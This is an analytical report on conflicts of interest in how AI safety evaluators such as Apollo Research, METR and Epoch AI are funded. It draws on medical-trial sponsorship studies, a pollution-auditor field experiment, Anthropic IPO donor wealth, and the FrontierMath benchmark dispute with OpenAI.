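Before it became a company, Apollo Research relied partly on donations. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for general support. When it announced the change, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that it would struggle to keep up as a nonprofit. It expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape that market.

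METR has raised $71 million, which casts some doubt on the claim that a nonprofit can't grow. But fundraising by one well-known organisation doesn't show that donors would support a whole industry.

The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo Research's first investment round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. None of them is a frontier AI company, which fits Apollo Research's ban on investments from the organisations it evaluates. The ban doesn't cover an investor's other holdings, so a fund that owned shares in both Apollo Research and an AI company could gain from a favourable evaluation of that company.

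Outside shareholders add to the conflict because they expect the business to grow. A charity that loses a client can shrink and carry on with its mission, but a company's investors will want to know why it lost an important customer and may press it to avoid losing another. Venture investors also usually make their money when a company is sold or lists its shares. A frontier AI company would be a plausible buyer for a business that makes safety tools, so Apollo Research could one day be evaluating a potential owner.

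The products create a further conflict. Apollo Research is building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents, and it wants to sell them first to companies that lead in developing or using such agents, including some whose models it evaluates. It might assess a model leniently to keep a customer. It might also exaggerate the risk of scheming, since companies that worry about scheming have more reason to buy a monitor. If a company relied on Apollo Research's monitor for safety, Apollo Research would be judging its own product whenever it assessed that company's safeguards.

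Apollo Research has created a separate team for its products, which should reduce the conflict of interest if the evaluators' pay and promotion don't depend on sales. Its published ban on grants and investments doesn't appear to cover product sales. Apollo could refuse to sell monitors to any company it evaluates, but it would then lose some of the customers it most wants.

Apollo Research's main safeguard against its shareholders is to reserve the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, and the first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors, with one seat in three or later two in six, can object to a bad decision and perhaps embarrass the other directors,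 but the others can outvote them if the board decides by simple majority.

Apollo Research also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take from the nonprofit, and then bought it at that price. Charitable donors will continue to pay part of the cost of its governance work and some of its research. This gives it some income that doesn't depend on customers, though customers and investors will matter more as the product business grows.

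### Evidence from medicine

Researchers have compared industry-funded studies with other studies for decades. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed many of these comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

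*Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, in the earlier Cochrane review from 2012, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome as independently funded ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies were positive, about 79 of every 100 industry-funded studies would be. Industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

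The 2012 review's most useful finding for AI evaluation is that industry-funded and other studies did not differ in their risk of bias, a measure of weaknesses in how researchers designed and ran a study. One possible explanation for their different conclusions is that industry-funded researchers claimed more than their data justified. If so, a reader who checked only the methods could have missed the problem.

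AI evaluators have at least as much room for interpretation. Two evaluators could run the same tests on a model, and one could report that it "rarely" deceives its users while the other reports that it "sometimes" does. A second organisation can help by checking whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. A company could pay for the original assessment and have an organisation it doesn't pay do this check.

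Getting part of the funding from other sources may not solve the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent). When industry shared the cost with others, results still favoured it in 85 of 106 trials (80 percent). Both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general, because these were the most cited trials and people may cite successful treatments more than failures.

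The link between funding and results doesn't appear everywhere. Of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found a significant association and six did not. Comparing published trials also can't fully rule out the possibility that companies sponsored only the ones they expected to succeed.

Nobody could yet make a similar comparison for AI. Evaluators have published only dozens of reports on frontier models. Paid and unpaid evaluators also use different tests on different models, so a difference in their conclusions might not be due to payment.

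An AI company's interests in an evaluation are also more complicated than a drug company's interests in a trial. It may want its model found both safe and very capable, but capability is often what makes a model dangerous. A company that sells its model to security firms, for example, might welcome a report that the model can break into computer systems. Payment could therefore lead an evaluator to exaggerate some dangers and play down others.

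### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Because companies choose which studies to sponsor, the best evidence about payment comes from an experiment that took the choice away from them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year field experiment with a different system.

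They divided the plants into two groups. In one, the plants carried on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers changed three things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, so the plant could not threaten to withhold the fee.
3. They had other people measure the pollution again at a random selection of plants, so an auditor who made up a figure risked exposure.

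Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and declared far fewer polluting plants compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, which suggests that honest audits changed how they operated.

The experiment gives much stronger evidence about incentives than the medical comparisons. Plants in the two groups were similar apart from chance differences, so the new rules must have caused most of the improvement. But the researchers made all three changes together, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone.

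This matters for METR and Apollo Research, because neither has adopted the full set of changes.

| | Gujarat's usual system | The new system in the trial | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The plant | Chance | The company and METR agree to work together | The company and Apollo Research agree to work together |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Donors, with free tokens from companies | Usually the company |
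| Does anyone repeat the tests at random? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can the company refuse an assessment before release? | No | No | Usually | Usually |

METR's rule resembles the central pool. It removes the fee, but the company can still choose a different evaluator next time, or none. Apollo Research's ban on outcome-dependent pay is weaker than any of the changes in Gujarat, where auditors under the old system presumably knew what their clients wanted without being offered an explicit bonus.

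Copying the whole system would be hard because random assignment needs evaluators who can do much the same work. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model for scheming or loss of control, and they use different methods. There are also only a few frontier AI companies. If METR were randomly assigned to Anthropic and Apollo Research to OpenAI, nobody could tell whether a difference in the findings came from the companies or the evaluators.

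AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than pollution audits. A second team can measure the same chimney soon after the first, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the team starts. Pollution auditors compare their measurements with a legal limit, while AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure and what level is dangerous.

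Evaluators could still apply the idea on a smaller scale. Outsiders could repeat some of the tests once a company releases the model. An evaluator could also save its transcripts and let another organisation check a random sample under the same confidentiality rules. Neither check would catch every problem, but an evaluator that expects others to check its work has less reason to slant its results.

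### Putting a fund between the payer and the evaluator

A fund can separate the company that provides the money from the evaluator that receives it. How much this helps depends on who controls the fund and chooses the recipients.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, announced its AI Safety Fund in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors initially committed more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included both independent experts and experts from AI companies.

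A researcher supported by such a fund has less reason to please any one company, since no single contributor can cut off the grant. But the companies still have influence as a group, because they decide whether to put in more money and their experts can affect which topics seem worth funding. Even if nobody openly objected, a proposal that threatened the whole industry might not do as well as one to show that a single company's safeguards are weak.

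In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support the fund, along with public bodies and philanthropic organisations, but the institute runs the selection process. The companies' remaining influence comes mainly through the institute, which needs developers to cooperate when it tests frontier models and so has a reason to stay on good terms with companies that contribute to its fund.

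Charitable donors can pool their money without involving the companies. The Audacious Project raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and RAND, an American research organisation, including the $17 million for METR. This avoids the conflict of interest that comes with taking AI companies' money, though METR still has to satisfy the donors or the people who choose projects for them.

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project mostly give grants for research. Neither offers a general way to pay for the assessment of a particular company's model, so they don't replace Apollo Research's fees or the donations that let METR work for free.

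A fund that did this could follow the Gujarat trial more closely. Every frontier AI company would have to contribute, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, so none could punish a harsh evaluator by leaving. The fund would choose the evaluator for each assessment, rotate evaluators, and pay another organisation to repeat some of the tests. Evaluators would also need guaranteed access to the models, because a company could pay its full share and still refuse access to a particular evaluator.

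## Vetting donors, including those whose wealth comes from AI companies

METR can refuse payment from AI companies because donors pay for its work. But many people who want to fund AI safety research got rich from AI companies, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made some of them much richer. An organisation that turns down an AI company's money still has to decide whether to take money from that company's founders, staff and shareholders.

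### What to check before accepting a gift

A recipient should first find out where the money comes from, because the name on the bank transfer may not be the donor's. METR, for example, recommends giving through the donation platform Every.org and receives those gifts in batches. This is convenient for small gifts, but for a large one, the recipient can ask how the donor made the money and whether anyone else contributed.

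The organisation should then ask what the donor could gain from the findings. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark. He is a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI investment fund, so a new measure of AI progress could help his business as well as the public. Epoch AI could address this by giving him the results no earlier than anyone else.

Conditions on a donation can turn a donor's preference into control over the work. A donor can reasonably want the money spent on biology and not mathematics, but asking to approve the report, or holding back half the money until the results are in, is much less reasonable.

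A gift also matters more to an organisation with a smaller budget. A $500,000 gift covers half of a $1 million budget, but only 2.5 percent of a $20 million budget. Organisations should count together donors who are likely to stop giving at the same time. If 40 Anthropic employees each give $50,000 in shares, a fall in Anthropic's share price could shrink all 40 gifts the next year, so the recipient should treat them as one donor giving $2 million.

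Finally, the recipient should work out what it would do if it had to give the money back. Few charities thought much about this before 2022.

### When the money has to go back

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that paid for a lot of AI safety work in 2022. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

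Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes two ways the collapse hurt charities. Some had counted on grants that the fund had promised but never paid. Others had received their grants and then faced demands to return them.

The sums were large for the organisations involved:

- The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. It argued that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required.
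- Effective Ventures, a charity that housed projects such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million. That was as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Only some of its projects concerned AI.
- The estate went to court in 2023 for records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, about $6.5 million that FTX had given it the year before.

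These charities could face claims even if they had done nothing wrong. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, including payments for which the company got nothing of similar value in return. A charity that accepted a gift usually can't argue, as a supplier could, that it sold FTX something at a fair price.

Suppose a research group receives $3 million from a new donor and has spent $2 million of it when an estate demands the whole sum. The group has to find $2 million elsewhere, and its other donors gave their money for research, not to settle a debt. It could have protected itself by never spending more of the gift than its own reserves could replace. This would slow the research, so it makes more sense for gifts from a new, unaudited fortune than for those from an old foundation.

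Donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic pose less risk of clawbacks than FTX did. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is probably right about money that has already arrived. But FTX also hurt charities by not paying money it had promised. If a charity hires people because an Anthropic employee has promised it shares, the shares could be worth half as much by the time they arrive.

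### The new wealth at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares before the company went public. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20 percent of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. In February 2026, after a funding round at a $380 billion valuation, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in total.

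The public offering was far bigger. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). When it closed on 20 November, the offering totalled 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million of those shares for roughly $2 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or about $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

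All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Chief executive Dario Amodei has written that he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). In March, Transformer estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the February valuation. By November they were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

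Charities shouldn't budget on the founders' pledges being worth $112 billion. At that valuation, the pledges equal about 1.35 billion shares, so each dollar off the share price reduces their value by about $1.35 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, but by 24 November they had fallen below the offer price. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (Dagens PS, 2026) pointed out that the pledges are also voluntary and the founders can withdraw them.

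Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has agreed to match their gifts, giving three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each one from newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and the company could add about $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of this money hasn't reached anyone yet.

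The matching scheme makes it harder to separate a company's money from its employees' money. If a long-serving employee gives an evaluator $1 million in shares, Anthropic adds $3 million. An evaluator that accepts gifts from staff but not from companies would have to turn down the $3 million.

Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund with 5 percent of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. Researchers in this field will face the same choice as safety evaluators, since Anthropic has an interest in whether people blame AI for job losses.

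### How donors could steer a field without giving orders

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Some critics worry that this money will change AI safety research even if every donor is sincere and nobody tells researchers what to conclude.

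If 200 Anthropic employees each chose a charity on their own, they would still know many of the same researchers, have read many of the same arguments and own shares in the same company. Most of them presumably think that Anthropic does more good than harm, or they would have left. They would therefore tend to support research that helps a careful company build AI safely, and to pass over groups that want to stop the company from building it.

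The supported groups can hire more people and train the next generation of researchers, and their staff become the experts other donors consult. The groups that want Anthropic to stop get less money, publish less and begin to look marginal. A director who understands this may quietly drop a project that would annoy donors, without anyone asking her to.

Some evidence suggests that the donors belong to the same circles. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that the company's employees could be "a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

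Karnofsky also led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that depends on gifts from Anthropic's staff could technically meet this requirement by owning no shares, but it would still have the conflict of interest the rule is meant to prevent, because its income would rise and fall with the share price.

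Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence for that, because Coefficient Giving may think that protests don't work.

Defenders of these gifts reply that the donors don't all think alike. According to Dagens PS, more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10 percent of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation close to effective altruism. Fore put the company's staff at more than 2,500, so most of them have not signed the movement's best-known pledge. Anthropic has also funded supporters of regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who support AI safety regulation, although a company will naturally prefer regulation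 it can accept.

Counting employees also makes the donors look more varied than they are. The founders' pledges total $112 billion, and the estimate for employees is $23 billion. If those figures don't overlap, the seven founders, who run a company together, account for about 83 percent of the personal pledges. They may disagree about malaria or animal welfare, but they have all spent years on the same plan for making AI safe.

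Much of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI, but AI safety is a small field, so even a small share could change it. One percent of the founders' pledges would be about $1.1 billion, more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

Government money, which already supports METR and the Alignment Project, could balance some of this influence, because governments have different interests from Anthropic's staff. But it would have to grow very quickly to match what Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged.

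The most persuasive argument for accepting the money is that refusing it leaves useful work undone. A small group may have nobody else to ask, and a gift of $500,000 might pay two researchers for a year. This argument is stronger when outsiders can check the work. If a group studies how to make models easier to understand and publishes its methods, others can check its results, so it has little reason to refuse. A group that judges whether Anthropic's newest model is safe to release should refuse, even if it has to stay smaller, because few outsiders can check its verdict.

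Researchers could test whether this money steers the field by starting in spring 2027, before the employees can give most of their shares. They could sort AI safety groups by whether each has argued for binding limits on developers, and record their budgets. If the budgets of the groups that want limits grow as fast as the rest over the next few years, the critics are probably wrong about who gets the money.

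Comparing the groups' work would be a better test than comparing their growth, which may differ because donors have good reasons to think that some groups achieve little. Independent readers could compare what different groups write about the same Anthropic model, without knowing which groups take money from Anthropic staff, and judge whether each conclusion follows from the evidence. If the groups that take this money were consistently gentler, it would be hard to attribute the difference to donors' preferences among charities. Researchers could also ask directors, in confidence, which projects they had dropped and why.

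### METR's change of rule

METR used to accept some of this money. In *FYI*, a fundraising post, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping employees' gifts below half of its funding. The post seems to date from 2025, because a reply congratulates METR on the Audacious Project funding it got "last year", which METR announced in 2024.

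| Date | Whose gifts METR said it would refuse | Limit on gifts from other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2025 | Senior decision-makers at AI companies | Less than half of METR's funding |
| March 2026 | AI companies, their executives, and people METR works with directly on major risk decisions | None mentioned, but METR said it was much stricter in practice |
| By 6 May 2026 | All employees of frontier AI companies, including gifts made at their direction | No such gifts allowed |

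METR gave the March version in a statement to Transformer, and its Every.org fundraising page included the ban by 6 May. METR therefore seems to have written down the full ban within about two months, though it may already have been following a similar rule.

METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations "in order to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality". It has not linked the final change to Anthropic's rising value, but the timing suggests a connection. When Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, its employees' donations may have seemed unlikely to reach a limit of half METR's funding. They could easily have reached it after employees had the chance to sell $6 billion of shares.

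The old limit would have let METR depend heavily on employees of the companies it assesses. With a budget of $20 million, it could have taken just under $10 million from them, enough to pay for almost 25 staff if each costs $400,000 a year. METR could have lost the funding for all of those staff if it had published a report that angered the donors. The limits Barnes mentioned would also have allowed all of the money to come from employees of one company, or even from one very rich engineer.

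A percentage limit also makes the loss of other donations worse. Suppose METR limits gifts from AI company employees to half its budget, and gets $10 million from them and $10 million from everyone else. If the other donors then cut their gifts to $8 million, METR would have to turn away $2 million of the employees' money, and its budget would fall to $16 million. A director would be tempted to raise the limit instead. A cap of 10 percent for all employees together would have allowed only $2 million of the original $20 million, which METR could probably replace. A complete ban would be simpler than a cap, and METR has enough money to do without these gifts.

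The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and does not currently accept gifts from their employees. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policy on such gifts.

METR's notice to donors does not mention former employees or shareholders. Someone could leave Anthropic with $50 million in shares and give METR $1 million the following week. She would no longer have an employer to please, but she would still lose money if METR published something that lowered the share price, as would an outside investor. As worded, the notice would allow METR to accept donations from either of them but require it to refuse even $50 from a cook who works at Anthropic.

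Some of METR's donors have financial ties to AI companies. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. It also lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it. Tallinn has helped to found groups that warn about the dangers of AI, so owning part of an AI company doesn't necessarily stop a donor from supporting its critics. But a ban based on where donors work doesn't cover some of the people with the most money at stake.

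Pooled funds, which combine gifts from many donors, create another gap. The phrase "at the direction of" rules out gifts that an employee tells a donor-advised fund to make to METR, and should also rule out money that Anthropic adds to those gifts. It doesn't obviously apply if the employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving.

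METR could ask Longview to keep gifts from AI company employees out of the grants it makes to METR, but the effect might be small. Longview could pay METR with other donors' money and use the employees' gifts for everything else, and METR might receive the same amount. It would still help METR to know what share of a fund's money comes from AI company staff, because a fund can do without their gifts if they make up 5 percent of its money but not if they make up 60 percent.

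METR could extend the ban to former employees until they sell their shares, and to anyone who holds a large part of their wealth in a frontier AI company. It couldn't sensibly exclude every shareholder, because Anthropic is now publicly traded, like Google and Meta, and many people with a pension will own a little of all three.

### Epoch AI's dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI far more than all its other listed donors together. On 1 November 2026, the gifts with stated amounts on Epoch AI's list came to $50,056,707, divided as follows:

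| Donor | Total listed since 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |

Much of the total comes from a single grant of $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving made to Epoch AI in October 2026, roughly doubling what it had given before. Coefficient Giving's share is still 93 percent if all funding from that month is excluded. Tallinn and the fund that mostly distributes his money account for more than half of the rest, so the list has fewer independent sources than names.

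The list leaves out gifts under $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant whose amount Epoch AI does not state, and fees from clients such as Google DeepMind and Bridgewater. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is therefore lower than 95.6 percent, though the omitted income since 2022 would have to total about $9.8 million for the share to fall to 80 percent. At either share, Epoch AI would have to shrink a great deal if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it and no other funder took its place.

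Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so this dependence is less worrying than similar dependence on Google would be, and much of its money is unrestricted. But a funder this large can still affect which questions seem worth studying. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has urged other donors to correct its blind spots. It is also the primary funder of Transformer, which reported this.

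Epoch AI's main donors have also had ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company Meta now develops frontier models, and he invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Most of Epoch AI's donated money therefore traces back to someone who has had a stake in two companies whose models it ranks.

How much this matters depends on what Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, still own and who would get the profits. If a charity holds the shares, a rise in their price makes nobody richer, but the charity and the groups that depend on its grants would still benefit if AI companies did well. Coefficient Giving has rules for its staff's conflicts of interest, but those can't remove its donors' interests.

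Epoch AI could depend less on Coefficient Giving by finding other donors, but many of the obvious ones have stronger conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, so Anthropic employees' money could soon reach Epoch AI through it. A hundred gifts from Anthropic employees would make Epoch AI's donor list look more varied, but they would all depend on how well one company does. Long grants from foundations with no AI holdings would help more, as would enough savings to keep the organisation running for a year or two after a donor leaves.

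### Epoch AI's own shares in AI companies

Epoch AI also has a conflict of interest in how it invests those savings. It holds semiconductor and AI shares, hoping they will gain value when its work matters most, a strategy that some effective altruists call mission hedging.

Suppose Epoch AI has $10 million in savings and puts $2 million of it into AI shares. If AI advances quickly and the shares double, it gains $2 million just when governments and the public badly need good information about AI. If the industry disappoints and the shares halve, it loses $1 million when, on this reasoning, it has less to do.

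The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. In a crash, people would want to know whether AI progress had really slowed or investors had only lost confidence, and Epoch AI would be one of the best organisations to tell them. At the same time, its investment clients might cancel their contracts and its donors might have less to give. A crash is a realistic possibility. The Nasdaq, the exchange on which Anthropic listed, fell more than 11 percent between early October and 19 November 2026, while investors worried about an AI bubble.

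The shares also give Epoch AI a reason to prefer some findings over others. For example, a report that chip sales were about to slow could lower the value of its savings. This conflict is milder than if the researchers owned the shares personally, because any profit goes to the charity, but they still have an indirect interest because the charity pays their salaries.

A holding of a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly influence anyone, but it would also add very little to an organisation that has just received $22.7 million from one funder. A holding large enough to add substantially to the organisation's funds in a boom would also worry readers.

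Epoch AI could publish the size of the holding and ban trades in the weeks before it releases a major finding. It could also move the money into a fund that tracks the whole stock market, which would still include Nvidia, Google and other AI companies. Epoch AI would then keep part of the hedge without betting specifically on the industry it measures.

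## Agreeing on secrecy, ownership, access and the right to publish

Once an organisation has accepted a partner, the two have to agree on what each may see, own and publish. Epoch AI got some of these terms right and others badly wrong when it built FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI. It kept the right to publish any score it measured, but agreed not to name OpenAI publicly without permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know an AI company was paying for them.

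### The FrontierMath agreement

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided technical expertise as well as money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement from January 2025, gives the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements.
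- Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI could not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before it publicly disclosed OpenAI's involvement.

Clients usually own the work they commission, but OpenAI's ownership was a problem because it had bought a test used to evaluate its own models. OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked and study the solutions, while Google and Anthropic could do neither.

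More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, for which Epoch AI had advertised fees of $300 to $1,000 per problem. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or write them in online editing tools, while a company whose models would be tested on the problems had most of the answers.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. It had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose their partnership before then, but OpenAI did not give it until shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch AI updated the FrontierMath paper that day, about seven hours before OpenAI's broadcast, to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and the new one did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

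### The dispute over o3's score

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, when other models solved less than 2 percent. Many readers assumed that no AI company had access to the problems. The technology site Ars Technica had reported in November that the questions were being kept unpublished so that companies could not train on them.

In January 2025, critics pointed out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and apparently had the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI confirmed this and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing either fact. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

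The contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, but many knew nothing about the sponsorship. A mathematician who objected to helping any AI company could have decided whether to contribute without knowing which company it was.

Epoch AI's staff also described the holdout set inconsistently. Besiroglu wrote as though it already existed, while the project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing it. Epoch AI formally stated that it was "finalizing" the set. OpenAI had therefore announced its score before anyone could check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

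Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10 percent, compared with OpenAI's 25 percent. It suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power for each problem, or tested it on a different selection of problems. OpenAI had said that its score came from a setting that used a lot of computing power. The model it released also differed from the one it had tested in December.

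The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's result seems to have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25 percent on the earlier set means 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 problems and o3 had failed every new one, it would still have scored about 16 percent. Differences in the model, its software or its computing power must account for the rest, unless the later set left out many of the problems o3 had solved.

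### What the dispute did and did not establish

Epoch AI admitted the late disclosure, the unequal access and the failure to inform contributors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

There are some reasons to think it did not. Glazer said he personally believed the score was legitimate, though Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own tests. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little time to use the problems, since Epoch AI started creating them only around September 2024. A model that had memorised hundreds of solutions would probably have scored much higher than 25 percent.

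None of this rules out a smaller advantage. A promise not to train on the problems would not have prevented one, because a developer can also use a test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it makes 20 versions that would each solve 25 percent of 300 such problems on average. If chance affected each version's answers independently, the best of the 20 would score nearly 30 percent. The developer could announce that score without having trained on the problems, although the chosen version would be no better than the others.

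Critics who worry about dangerous AI objected instead that the benchmark would help OpenAI build more capable models sooner. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to warn the world about advanced AI, and would have refused to help a company develop it. This objection would stand even if o3's score was legitimate.

### Epoch AI's apology and its later work for OpenAI

Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder and made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also contacted the mathematicians individually to answer their concerns.

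Epoch AI did not promise to stop selling benchmarks to companies whose models it tests, or to withhold the answers from those companies. OpenAI had already commissioned, and would also own, a set of even harder problems that became Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

The partnership continued after the dispute. Epoch AI lists two projects for OpenAI in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related project, FrontierMath: Open Problems. OpenAI is no longer the only company paying for work connected with the benchmark, as Epoch AI also lists work for Google DeepMind that involved testing an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

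Epoch AI has since used held-back problems to check at least one record score. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them, and the model solved 5 of those, or 18 percent. It solved 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, or 50 percent. If the model had relied on memorised solutions, it would have scored higher on the 28. But such a wide gap suggests the held-back problems may have been easier, which could hide a small benefit from OpenAI's access.

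In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on those 43 in September. If Epoch AI was still holding back a similar share of the problems, the model must have solved almost all of the held-back ones too, so access to the other solutions can't explain its score.

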